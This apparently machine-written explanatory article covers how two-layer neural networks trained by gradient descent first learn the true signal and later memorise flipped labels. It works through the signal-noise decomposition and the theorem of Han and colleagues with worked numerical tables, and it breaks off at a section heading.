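# How neural networks memorise wrong labels, and when the flip rate sets a lower bound on test error

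## What setting makes label memorisation possible to analyse?

Label noise means wrong labels in a classifier's training data. Suppose an annotator labels 100 photographs as aeroplanes or cars and gets 10 wrong. A large neural network trained on them for long enough will usually reproduce all 100 labels, including the 10 mistakes. Nothing about aeroplanes or cars in general could lead to those 10 wrong labels, so the network must have learned something specific to each of the 10 photographs, which researchers call memorisation. What it learned to reproduce the mistakes may also make it misclassify new photographs.

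Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analysed this process mathematically from the start of training until the network had fitted its data, and derived a lower bound on the resulting error. To make the analysis possible, they replaced photographs with artificial data of a very simple structure and used a network with only two layers. The meaning of their theorem depends largely on how they set up this artificial problem.

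Every training example has a true label and an observed label, and the training procedure uses only the observed one. An example is clean if the two labels match and flipped if they differ. With two classes, written +1 and −1, the flip rate is the probability that an example's observed label is wrong. This rate may differ between the classes, so $\tau_+$ denotes the rate for positive examples and $\tau_-$ the rate for negative ones. Theories of label noise usually assume flip rates below one half, because at one half the observed labels carry no information about the inputs, and above it the opposite of the true rule fits them better.

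A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training loss is the average mismatch between the network's outputs and the observed labels over the training set. Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly computing how it would respond to a small change in each weight, then moving all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. A network is overparameterised when it has far more weights than it needs to fit the training labels, so it can fit wrong labels as well. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) trained a network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, nearly a hundred weights per image. After 200 passes through the data, the network fitted even randomly corrupted labels almost perfectly.

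Test error is the share of new examples that the trained network gets wrong, but papers score the network against different labels, which can confuse comparisons. Han and colleagues use true labels, so a classifier that always predicts the true label has a test error of zero. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, use test labels flipped at the same rate as the training labels, so the same classifier has a test error equal to the flip rate, $p$.

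### Lazy training and feature learning

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that part of the network responds to, such as a wing-shaped edge. Feature learning means that training changes what those parts respond to. Much of the earlier theory of label noise covered only networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values, which excludes feature learning.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave this regime its usual definition. Write $w_0$ for the starting weights and $f(w,x)$ for the network's output on input $x$. Near the start, a straight-line approximation describes how the output depends on the weights:

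$$\bar f(w,x) = f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot (w-w_0).$$

The approximation's output equals its starting value plus the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the output's initial sensitivity to that weight. Training the approximation always gives similar results to training the real network for the first few steps. Training is "lazy" if the results stay similar until the end.

A lazy network behaves as a kernel method, a classifier that judges a new input by its similarity to each of the training inputs. The similarity function is

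$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot \nabla_w f(w_0,x'),$$

which counts two inputs as similar if their outputs react in the same way to small changes of the starting weights. Only $w_0$ appears in the formula, so the similarities never change. Training can decide how much each comparison counts, and nothing else. This makes the mathematics tractable, because linear models are well understood.

Chizat and colleagues traced the lazy behaviour of very wide networks to scale. Large initial weights produce it, and so does dividing the summed output of $m$ hidden units by $\sqrt m$ instead of $m$. The lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also stress that infinitely wide networks need not be lazy, and that those that are not can perform better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues got 91.0% test accuracy from a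 wide ResNet trained in the normal way and 56.7% from its linearised version. For a wide VGG-11, an older design, the figures were 89.7% and 61.7%. Part of the gap is numerical, because the linearised problems were badly conditioned and reached only 55% and 61% accuracy on the training images. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4% on test images. Even so, the difference is large enough to doubt that a lazy theory captures how successful networks work.

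Within the lazy theories, Li and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, stopped after a limited number of steps, assigns every training input its true label even though a constant fraction of the observed labels are wrong. At that point the weights are still near their starting values, and they would have to move much further to fit the wrong labels. The proof requires inputs that fall into tight clusters, with one true label per cluster and only a small share of mistakes in each. Every mislabelled input therefore has near-copies with the right label, which makes the problem considerably easier than it is with photographs.

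*On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, 2023) does not assume clustered data. It assumes an infinitely wide network, whose sensitivities $\nabla_w f$ stay constant during training. Flipping an example's label reverses its contribution to the gradient. If a fraction $\delta$ of the labels are wrong, the clean contributions within a class initially outweigh the flipped ones by a ratio of $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 1.5 when 40% are wrong. The clean examples therefore determine the direction of the gradient at first, but their contributions shrink as the network fits them. Once they no longer outweigh the flipped contributions, the network begins to fit the flipped examples too.

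So a network can fit clean examples first without learning any features. Liu and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve of test error when they trained ordinary kernel machines to separate handwritten sevens from nines with 40% label noise. The fact that networks fit clean examples before mislabelled ones is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of why they do.

A lazy theory cannot describe how training changes what the network responds to. In such a theory, the network keeps the detectors it drew at random, so we cannot use it to study whether training has turned them towards the wing or towards a speck in the sky behind it. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) states that feature learning is impossible in this regime. The same objection applies to *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019), whose guarantees concern methods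 closely related to kernel ridge regression, a kernel method that penalises complicated solutions.

Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also left the late period largely open. They explain why a network should eventually fit the wrong labels, and they expect its test performance to suffer, but they do not prove how large the test error must then be. Kernel analysis can go further. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) derives exact test-error curves for a family of fixed kernels, all the way to a perfect fit of the training labels. It does not explain how a trained network arrives at its internal representation, which Han and colleagues wanted to follow.

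### The data: a signal patch and a noise patch

The artificial data come from Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, who modelled them loosely on images. A photograph consists of many patches, and only some of them have anything to do with what it shows. Their model keeps two patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers:

$$x=(y\mu,\ \xi)\ \text{ or }\ (\xi,\ y\mu),\qquad y=\pm1,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I_d).$$

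The true label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch of each example contains $y\mu$, where the signal $\mu$ is a vector shared by all examples. The other patch, $\xi$, consists of $d$ independent Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. It is drawn afresh for each example and carries no information about the class. The order of the two patches is random.

The observed label $\tilde y$ then arises from the true one by a coin toss with a biased coin:

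$$P(\tilde y=-1\mid y=+1)=\tau_+,\qquad P(\tilde y=+1\mid y=-1)=\tau_-,\qquad 0<\tau_+,\tau_-<\tfrac12 .$$

The word "noise" has two meanings here. Label noise means wrong labels. The noise patch is the random part of an input, and every example has one, whether or not its label was flipped.

Flipping a label leaves both patches unchanged. A flipped positive example still contains $+\mu$, like every clean positive example, but has the label −1. A rule that uses only the signal must give the clean and flipped examples the same answer. If a network reproduces both labels, it must be using $\xi$, the only relevant difference between the two inputs. Memorisation is visible in this model because the general pattern and the accidental detail are separate vectors, whereas a photograph has no clear line between them.

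Cao and colleagues had no flipped labels, and made the noise patches exactly perpendicular to the signal. Kou and colleagues added flips at a single rate and dropped the perpendicularity. Han and colleagues took over that version, allowed a separate flip rate for each class, and studied a different balance between signal and noise. The usual measure of that balance is the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d},$$

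the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. In their simulation, which has 100 training examples, a flip rate of 0.1 and patches of 2,000 numbers, the signal has length 20 and a noise patch about 45. The irrelevant part of each input is more than twice as long as the informative part.

### Why a random patch can identify its example

In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas in two dimensions they can meet at any angle. The memorisation in this model depends on the vectors being nearly perpendicular.

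Noise patches from different examples are nearly orthogonal because the terms in their inner product mostly cancel. The inner product of a patch with itself is a sum of $d$ squares, all positive, and comes to about $\sigma^2 d$. The inner product of two different patches is a sum of $d$ products of independent numbers, about half of them positive and half negative, so its typical size is only $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. Relative to the patches' lengths, the overlap is therefore around $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=2000$ that is about 1/45, which corresponds to an angle within one or two degrees of a right angle. A set of 100 such patches has 4,950 pairs, and very likely all of them are within six degrees of a right angle.

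A simple calculation shows what this allows. Ignore the signal completely, build the vector

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde y_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2},$$

and classify an input by the sign of the inner product of $v$ with its noise patch. For training example $k$, the $k$-th term of the sum contributes exactly $\tilde y_k$. The other 99 terms contribute a random amount of typical size $\sqrt{99/2000}\approx 0.22$, which is very unlikely to overturn a +1 or a −1. The rule almost certainly reproduces all 100 observed labels, right and wrong alike. Given a new noise patch, it has nothing but the random remainder to go on, and its answer is a coin toss. Each noise patch works like a serial number: it picks out its own example and says nothing about any other. Cao and colleagues make the general point that once $d$ exceeds the number of examples $n$, a classifier can fit the training set from the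 noise patches alone and still be useless on new data.

The proofs use a more careful version of this estimate. Except with some small probability $\delta$, all the noise patches satisfy

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2 d\le\|\xi_i\|^2\le\tfrac32\sigma^2 d,\qquad |\langle\xi_i,\xi_k\rangle|\le 2\sigma^2\sqrt{d\log(6n^2/\delta)}\quad(i\ne k),$$

so their squared lengths grow in proportion to $d$ while their overlaps grow only as its square root, up to a logarithm. A similar bound limits the overlap between each noise patch and the signal. A proof also has to survive the unlucky case where the small overlaps with all the other examples point the same way and add up to something like $n/\sqrt d$. Keeping that sum small requires $d$ to be larger than $n^2$, and Han and colleagues assume so, with a large constant and logarithmic factors on top. For 100 examples this means patches of well over 10,000 numbers.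 Their own simulation, with 2,000, falls short of the condition and shows the predicted behaviour anyway, so the requirement probably owes more to the method of proof than to the phenomenon.

### The network and its training

The network has $2m$ filters, each a vector of $d$ weights. Half of them count towards the class +1 and half towards −1:

$$f(W,x)=F_{+1}(x)-F_{-1}(x),$$

$$F_j(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_{j,r},\,y\mu\rangle)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_{j,r},\,\xi\rangle)\Big],\qquad j=\pm1.$$

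$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each side of the network takes the inner product of each of its $m$ filters with each of the two patches, applies ReLU, adds the results for the two patches, and averages over the filters. The output is the positive side's average minus the negative side's, and its sign is the prediction. The network is convolutional in the sense that every filter applies to both patches in the same way, so the order of the patches makes no difference. Training adjusts the filters, while the output weights stay at $+1/m$ and $-1/m$. According to the analysis of Chizat and colleagues, dividing by $m$ lets even a very wide network avoid the lazy regime.

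The product $\tilde y f(W,x)$ is the margin of an example. It is positive when the network agrees with the observed label. The loss on a single example is the logistic loss,

$$\ell=\log\!\big(1+e^{-\tilde y f(W,x)}\big),$$

and the training loss is its average over all $n$ examples. At a margin of 0 the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. At a margin of 3 it is 0.05, and at −3 it is 3.05. No example's loss can be negative, so if the average falls below $\log 2/n$, every single loss is below $\log 2$ and every margin is positive. For 100 examples the threshold is about 0.007. A network that gets under it has reproduced all the observed labels, and with them every mistake.

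Training is full-batch gradient descent, which means that each step uses the whole training set and not a random part of it. The filters start as Gaussian random vectors, small enough that their responses to both patches begin near zero. Each step then changes a filter as follows, with $\eta$ for the step size:

$$w_{j,r}\leftarrow w_{j,r}+\frac{\eta\, j}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big[\mathbf 1(\langle w_{j,r},\xi_i\rangle\ge 0)\,\tilde y_i\,\xi_i+\mathbf 1(\langle w_{j,r},y_i\mu\rangle\ge 0)\,y_i\tilde y_i\,\mu\Big],$$

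$$g_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\tilde y_i f(W,x_i)}} .$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so an example changes a filter only along patches on which the filter is currently active. The factor $g_i$ scales the effect of example $i$. It is one half at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at −3, so examples the network gets wrong have much more influence than those it already fits.

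The product $y_i\tilde y_i$ in the signal term is +1 for a clean example and −1 for a flipped one, so clean and flipped examples push a filter in opposite directions along $\mu$. Only example $i$ contains the noise patch $\xi_i$, so no other example opposes its effect along $\xi_i$. Training moves each filter only along $\mu$ and the $n$ noise patches, so the filter always equals its starting vector plus a multiple of each of these vectors, and the proof reduces to tracking those multiples.

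After training, Han and colleagues measure the test error $P(y f(W,x)<0)$, the probability that the output and the true label have opposite signs. Unusually, the noise patches in the test inputs are perturbed copies of those in the training set.

### What the model leaves out

Real annotators mislabel blurred pictures more often than sharp ones, and confuse some pairs of classes more often than others. Wei, Zhu and colleagues observe in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* that synthetic label noise often fails to match real-world patterns, and Han and colleagues list the restriction to random flips among the limitations of their analysis. This restriction matters for the mechanism because, if the chance of a flip depended on the picture, something other than a serial number would distinguish flipped examples, and a network could learn that as a pattern.

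The feature to be learned is also very simple. It is a single direction, $\mu$, present at full strength in every input. The two patches sum to $y\mu+\xi$, and the inner product of that sum with $\mu$ reveals the true class almost without error, so a linear classifier would be enough. In the simulation, the inner product is +400 or −400, give or take about 20. *Random Feature Amplification* criticises earlier work on label noise for covering only problems on which linear classifiers perform well, and the same criticism applies here. The network does learn a feature in this model, in the sense that its filters turn towards $\mu$, but a simpler method could find it too.

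The setting also leaves out rare or atypical examples, which are common in real collections. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, argue that the models of Cao and colleagues and Kou and colleagues predict harmful overfitting under the very conditions common in such collections, although overparameterised networks rarely suffer from it in practice. Depth may be part of the explanation. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained image classifiers with random labels on a fifth of the training images, small and shallow networks got worse late in training, while larger and deeper ones showed almost no deterioration. A theory of two-layer networks cannot represent that difference. The size condition is also far from practice. For the 50,000 digit images in the experiment by Li and colleagues, $n^2$ is 2.5 billion, and no image has patches that large.

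Han and colleagues proved that training in this setting has two stages. In the first, the network predicts the true label of every training example, so it disagrees with the observed label of every flipped one. In the second, the training loss approaches zero, the network fits the wrong labels using the noise patches, and its error on their test distribution is at least half the smaller of the two flip rates.

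## Why does the network learn the true pattern first?

Training moves the filters only along the signal $\mu$ and the training examples' noise patches, so what the network learns first depends on which of these directions the filters move along fastest. Cao and colleagues devised the signal-noise decomposition to track this movement, and the whole proof in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* is based on it.

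### Splitting a filter into signal and noise

After $t$ steps of training, filter $r$ on side $j$ of the network equals

$$w_{j,r}^{(t)}=w_{j,r}^{(0)}+j\,\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

The first term is the filter's random starting value. The signal coefficient $\gamma$ measures how far the filter has moved along the signal, and the noise coefficient $\rho_i$ measures the same for the noise patch of example $i$. All coefficients start at zero. The factor $j$ makes $\gamma$ grow when a filter turns in the correct direction, which is $+\mu$ for positive-side filters and $-\mu$ for negative-side filters. With 100 training examples and patches of 2,000 numbers, the decomposition replaces a filter's 2,000 weights with 101 coefficients.

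Dividing by the squared lengths makes the coefficients easy to interpret. The inner product of $\mu/\|\mu\|^2$ with $\mu$ is exactly 1, and the noise patches are nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ and to each other. So if its starting weights were small, a positive-side filter with $\gamma=2$ and $\rho_{17}=0.1$ gives about 2 on $\mu$ and about 0.1 on the noise patch of example 17.

Cao and colleagues point out that the coefficients also indicate how well the network will do on new data, because large noise coefficients can make the training loss low, but a low test loss requires large signal coefficients.

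### One direction that all examples share

Substituting the decomposition into the gradient descent step gives one rule for each kind of coefficient. As before, $g_i$ is the influence of example $i$, which is one half at a margin of zero and larger when the network disagrees with the observed label:

$$\gamma_{j,r}^{(t+1)}=\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}+\frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,\mathbf 1(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},y_i\mu\rangle\ge0)\,y_i\tilde y_i,$$

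$$\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t+1)}=\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}+\frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|^2}{nm}\,g_i\,\mathbf 1(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},\xi_i\rangle\ge0)\,j\tilde y_i.$$

The first rule sums over the training set, so the effects of different examples on $\gamma$ add up, with the flipped ones counting negatively. Only example $i$ changes $\rho_i$, because the second rule has no such sum.

Only positive examples affect the signal coefficient of a positive-side filter that is active on $+\mu$, because only they contain $+\mu$. A larger output from this filter lowers the loss of the clean positive examples and raises the loss of the flipped ones, whose observed label is −1. Most of the examples are clean, so the filter moves towards $+\mu$. If a positive-side filter instead starts active on $-\mu$, the clean negative examples push it away from $-\mu$ and so towards $+\mu$. Its starting weights are small, so it soon becomes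 active on $+\mu$. The signal coefficient therefore grows in every filter, wherever it started.

The noise coefficient $\rho_i$ can only grow on the side of the network that matches the example's observed label, and it grows in the filters that are active on $\xi_i$. On the other side it can only fall, and it stops falling once the filter's response to $\xi_i$ is negative, because the ReLU then switches the filter off for that patch. These negative coefficients stay close to zero and hardly affect the output.

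Kou and colleagues describe how flipped labels could interfere with this. If the flipped examples had much larger values of $g_i$ than the clean ones, the sum in the first rule could turn negative, and the filters would start to learn $-\mu$. This cannot happen at the start of training, because small starting weights put every margin near zero and every $g_i$ near one half. The sign of the sum then depends only on whether there are more clean or flipped examples.

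### How fast the two parts grow

Han and colleagues bound the growth of the coefficients from above and below but do not state a simple early growth rate. A rough one follows from their update rules if we assume equal flip rates, $\tau$, in both classes, set every $g_i$ to one half, and ignore the small overlaps between patches.

A filter is active on the signal in half of the examples. Of these $n/2$ examples, a fraction $1-\tau$ increase the signal coefficient and a fraction $\tau$ decrease it, which leaves a net fraction of $1-2\tau$. Per step, the signal coefficient therefore gains

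$$\Delta\gamma\approx\frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac n2(1-2\tau)=\frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2(1-2\tau)}{4m}.$$

The squared length of a noise patch is about $\sigma^2d$, so a filter that is active on $\xi_i$ gains $\eta\sigma^2d/(2nm)$ along it. At random starting weights, about half of the filters are active on any given patch. The average gain over the $m$ filters on the side of the observed label is thus

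$$\Delta\bar\rho_i\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2d}{4nm}.$$

The step size and the number of filters cancel when we divide one by the other:

$$\frac{\Delta\gamma}{\Delta\bar\rho_i}\approx\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2d}(1-2\tau)=s(1-2\tau),\qquad s=n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 .$$

The simulation by Han and colleagues has $n=100$, $\|\mu\|=20$, $d=2000$, $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, so $s$ is 20 and the signal coefficient initially grows 16 times as fast as the average noise coefficient. About 50 examples affect a filter's signal coefficient, 45 of them clean and 5 flipped, which leaves a surplus of 40 clean examples. Each contributes in proportion to $\|\mu\|^2=400$, for a total of 16,000. Only one example contributes to each noise coefficient, in proportion to about 2,000. The signal coefficient therefore grows 8 times as fast as the noise coefficient of a filter that is active on the noise patch, and 16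 times as fast as the average noise coefficient, which includes inactive filters.

A single example has five times as much effect along its own noise patch as along the signal (2,000 against 400). The network learns the signal first only because so many examples share it. With the same patches and only five training examples, $s$ would be 1 and the ratio 0.8, and the noise coefficients would grow faster than the signal's.

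Flipped labels slow the signal's growth but don't change the early growth of the noise coefficients. The signal grows faster than the noise when $s$ exceeds $1/(1-2\tau)$, which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 5 at a flip rate of 0.4. If the classes have different flip rates, $\tau_+$ determines the signal's growth in positive-side filters and $\tau_-$ determines it in negative-side filters, because each side ends up responding to its own class's signal.

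### When the signal does not come first

The update rules don't guarantee that $s$ is large, and in the setting of Kou and colleagues it is small. They require $d$ to be at least a large constant times $n\|\mu\|^2\sigma^{-2}\log T^*$, where $T^*$ is the maximum number of training steps, so $s$ is at most a small constant divided by $\log T^*$. An example's margin then depends almost entirely on its own noise coefficients, which grow at about the same speed for clean and flipped examples. Kou and colleagues prove that the margins of any two examples never differ by more than a constant. The network therefore fits right and wrong labels at about the same time, while slowly learning the signal.

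A network can fail to learn the true pattern first even if every training label is correct. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition with a squared ReLU, correct labels and a small $s$. Ordinary gradient descent made the training loss arbitrarily small, but the test error stayed at 0.24 or above because the network had fitted the noise patches before it learned much of the signal.

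Their remedy was to flip a small, newly drawn set of labels at every step. They proved that this keeps the noise coefficients bounded by a constant while the signal coefficients continue to grow, and the test error becomes very small. This is plausible because all the examples share the direction $\mu$, so the occasional flips average out within each step, whereas only one example pushes along $\xi_i$, so flipping its label reverses the entire push. In the setting of Han and colleagues, the flips are permanent, so a flipped example pushes along its noise patch in the same direction at every step.

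The choice of ReLU also matters. In the network of Cao and colleagues, which raises the ReLU output to a power $q>2$, filters with a larger response learn faster, so a few filters outgrow the others. Signal learning then requires $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ to be large enough, rather than $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ as in the calculation above. With an ordinary ReLU, all active filters learn at the same speed, so averages over filters describe the network well.

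### From coefficients to predictions

To find out which labels the network reproduces, we need to convert coefficients into margins. Write $\bar\gamma_j$ for the average signal coefficient over the filters on side $j$, and $\bar\rho_i$ for the average noise coefficient of example $i$ over the filters on the side of its observed label. Lemma 5.1 of Han and colleagues says that, throughout training,

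$$\tilde y_i f(W,x_i)\approx\bar\gamma_{y_i}+\bar\rho_i\quad\text{for a clean example,}$$

$$\tilde y_i f(W,x_i)\approx\bar\rho_i-\bar\gamma_{y_i}\quad\text{for a flipped example.}$$

In a clean positive example, the signal patch is $+\mu$, and the positive-side filters respond to it with about $\gamma$. The negative-side filters have turned towards $-\mu$, so their response to $+\mu$ is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The positive-side filters have also learned the example's noise patch, which adds $\bar\rho_i$, so signal and noise both support the observed label.

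If the positive example's label is flipped, its signal patch is still $+\mu$ and still activates the positive side. But its observed label is −1, so the negative-side filters have learned its noise patch. The signal and noise therefore contribute with opposite signs, and the output is about $\bar\gamma_{+1}-\bar\rho_i$. Multiplying by the observed label gives $\bar\rho_i-\bar\gamma_{+1}$, so the network reproduces the wrong label only if $\bar\rho_i$ is larger than $\bar\gamma_{+1}$.

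The approximation has two sources of error. The first is the filters' response to the patches at the start of training, which is small because the starting weights are small. The second is the sum of all the small overlaps between patches, which stays small because $d$ must be much larger than $n^2$. Together they change the margin by at most a small constant.

A worked example shows how early the two kinds of example separate. Take the values from the simulation, including its step size of 0.1, and assume ten filters on each side, the number that Kou and colleagues used in theirs. Set the starting weights and the overlaps to zero, and apply the update rules with the margins from Lemma 5.1:

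| Step | Signal coefficient | Noise coefficient, clean | Noise coefficient, flipped | Margin, clean | Margin, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.28 | −1.09 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.55 | −1.25 |

After a single step, the network predicts the true class of every example, including those with flipped labels. Before training, its predictions depend on the random starting weights, so it matches some of the wrong labels by chance. These matches disappear as the signal grows, which explains why accuracy on the flipped labels fell to zero early in the simulation by Han and colleagues.

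The table also shows that the assumption of equal influence soon fails. By the third step, a flipped example's noise coefficient is growing more than three times as fast as a clean example's, and the signal coefficient is 7.5 times the flipped noise coefficient, down from 16 times. The ratio $s(1-2\tau)$ describes the first steps well but is unreliable much beyond them.

In a real network, even the first step can favour the wrong labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning modular arithmetic from partly wrong labels can fit the wrong labels earlier than the right ones. To check whether arithmetic was responsible, the paper also includes a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with randomly corrupted labels. After a single update on the full training set, the network reproduced a larger share of the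 wrong labels than of the right ones, both with 5% and with 20% of the labels corrupted. The paper's explanation is that the first few updates may bring more progress per example on the small corrupted subset, and that the clean structure dominates soon afterwards.

That network had ten classes and used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so neither the calculation above nor the theorem applies to it. The exception takes up little of the training time, but it suggests that "clean examples first" applies to the early period as a whole, and that the first update may be a poor place to test it.

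### How the proof works

Han and colleagues call the early period Stage I. Their Theorem 4.1 says that it ends at a step

$$T_1=\Theta\!\left(\frac{nm}{\eta\sigma^2d}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". By then, every signal coefficient has reached a constant size, and so has the noise coefficient of every example in the filters on its observed side that were active on its noise patch at the start. Every signal coefficient is larger than every noise coefficient. All clean examples have margins of at least zero and all flipped examples have margins of at most zero, so the network assigns every training example to its true class.

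The expression for $T_1$ comes from the noise coefficients. An active filter gains $\eta\sigma^2d\,g_i/(nm)$ per step along a noise patch, so if $g_i$ were 1, it would reach a coefficient of 1 in $nm/(\eta\sigma^2d)$ steps. With the values in the table, this is five steps. Kou and colleagues use a $T_1$ of the same order in their proof, but with their weaker signal the network has already fitted the flipped examples by then.

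The proof uses the geometry of the noise patches and the fact that, with high probability over the random starting weights, about half of the filters are active on each noise patch. For simplicity, Han and colleagues assume that each class contains exactly the numbers of clean and flipped examples expected from the flip rates.

The growth of the coefficients depends on the influences $g_i$, which depend on the margins, which in turn depend on the coefficients. Han and colleagues handle this circularity by induction over the training steps. They assume that the coefficients have stayed within certain limits up to some step, derive the margin formulas of Lemma 5.1 from this, and use those formulas to show that the coefficients stay within the limits at the next step. As long as the coefficients are no larger than a constant, the margins are also bounded, so every $g_i$ lies between some constant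 $c>0$ and 1. During Stage I, therefore, every example keeps some influence, and none has more than $1/c$ times the influence of another.

The next step is to show that filters active on a noise patch at the start remain active on it. Otherwise, the patch's noise coefficient could stop growing at an unpredictable time. In every step, example $i$ increases the response of such a filter to $\xi_i$ by at least $c\,\eta\sigma^2d/(2nm)$. The other examples can reduce this response through their overlaps with $\xi_i$, but by no more than about $\eta\sigma^2\sqrt d/m$ in total, up to a logarithmic factor. The increase outweighs the reduction if $\sqrt d$ is much larger than $n$, and this is where the proof uses the condition that $d$ exceed $n^2$. A similar comparison deals with the overlap between $\xi_i$ and the signal.

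With a constant set of active filters, the growth of the noise coefficients is easy to bound. After $t$ steps they lie between roughly $c\,\eta\sigma^2d\,t/(nm)$ and $\eta\sigma^2d\,t/(nm)$. For the signal coefficient, the proof assumes the worst case, in which every clean example has the smallest possible influence, $c$, and every flipped example has the largest, 1. The gain per step is then at least

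$$\frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{2m}\Big[(1-\tau)c-\tau\Big],$$

which is close to $c\,\eta\|\mu\|^2/(2m)$ if flips are rare. This worst case is far more pessimistic than the equal influences in the rough calculation, and Han and colleagues have to assume a very low flip rate to make up for it.

The rest follows from Lemma 5.1. The margin of a clean example is the sum of two growing quantities, so it soon exceeds the small approximation error and is positive. The margin of a flipped example after $t$ steps is at most about

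$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2d\,t}{nm}\Big(1-\frac{c\,s}{2}\Big),$$

plus the approximation error. If $s$ is sufficiently larger than $2/c$, this is negative at $T_1$, and the network assigns the flipped example to its true class. The theorem's further claim, that every signal coefficient exceeds every noise coefficient, is stronger than the predictions require. A filter that is active on a noise patch has about twice the average coefficient, so in the simulation the early advantage over an individual active filter is a factor of 8, compared with 16 for the average.

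The assumption that every $g_i$ stays above $c$ until $T_1$ still needs to be justified. A very strong signal would raise the clean examples' margins so quickly that their influence would fall below $c$ before then. Han and colleagues therefore need an upper limit on $s$ as well as a lower one, and they complete the proof by giving constants that satisfy both.

If training stopped at $T_1$, the network would make almost no errors on new examples. If training continues, the flipped examples have negative margins and the clean ones have positive margins, so $g_i$ is above one half for flipped examples and below one half for clean ones. The flipped examples therefore carry more weight, and their noise coefficients grow faster than the rest.

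## How does the network come to fit the wrong labels?

By the end of Stage I, each flipped example has more influence on the updates than a clean one. Running the earlier worked example for longer shows the effect:

| Step | Signal coefficient | Noise coefficient, clean | Noise coefficient, flipped | Margin, clean | Margin, flipped | Influence, clean | Influence, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
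| 3 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.55 | −1.25 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1.95 | −1.37 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 0.28 | 1.47 | 2.44 | −0.68 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 35 | 2.33 | 0.39 | 2.35 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The margin of a flipped example keeps falling until about step 6 and then starts to rise. By step 20, each flipped example has eight times the influence of a clean one. The 45 clean examples that affect a filter's signal coefficient now push it up with a total influence of 3.6, and the 5 flipped ones push it down with 3.3. In the first step these totals were 22.5 and 2.5. The signal coefficient still grows, but at less than 2% of its original speed.

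No other example opposes a flipped example along its own noise patch, so its noise coefficient, unlike the signal coefficient, grows slightly faster at step 20 than it did in the first step. Around step 35 it overtakes the signal coefficient, and the network begins to reproduce the wrong label. The flipped examples can cause this without outweighing the clean ones, as long as they nearly stop the signal coefficient from growing while their noise coefficients catch up.

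Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin had earlier measured the same change of balance in a simpler model, a network trained to separate handwritten sevens from nines with 40% of the labels wrong. The clean examples started with an advantage of 1.5 to 1, which had almost disappeared by the time the test error was lowest. The researchers also proved that this advantage shrinks steadily in an infinitely wide network. In the worked example, the corresponding ratio of total influence falls from 9 to 1.1.

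Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that a linear classifier goes through the same change. Their inputs form two clouds of points around opposite centres. The gradient at first points roughly along the line between the centres, then turns towards perpendicular directions once the classifier has learned that first direction. Given unlimited training time, the classifier memorises every wrong label. Their theorem uses slightly fewer input dimensions than examples, so the change doesn't depend on the very high dimension that Han and colleagues assume.

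### Can the network unlearn the signal?

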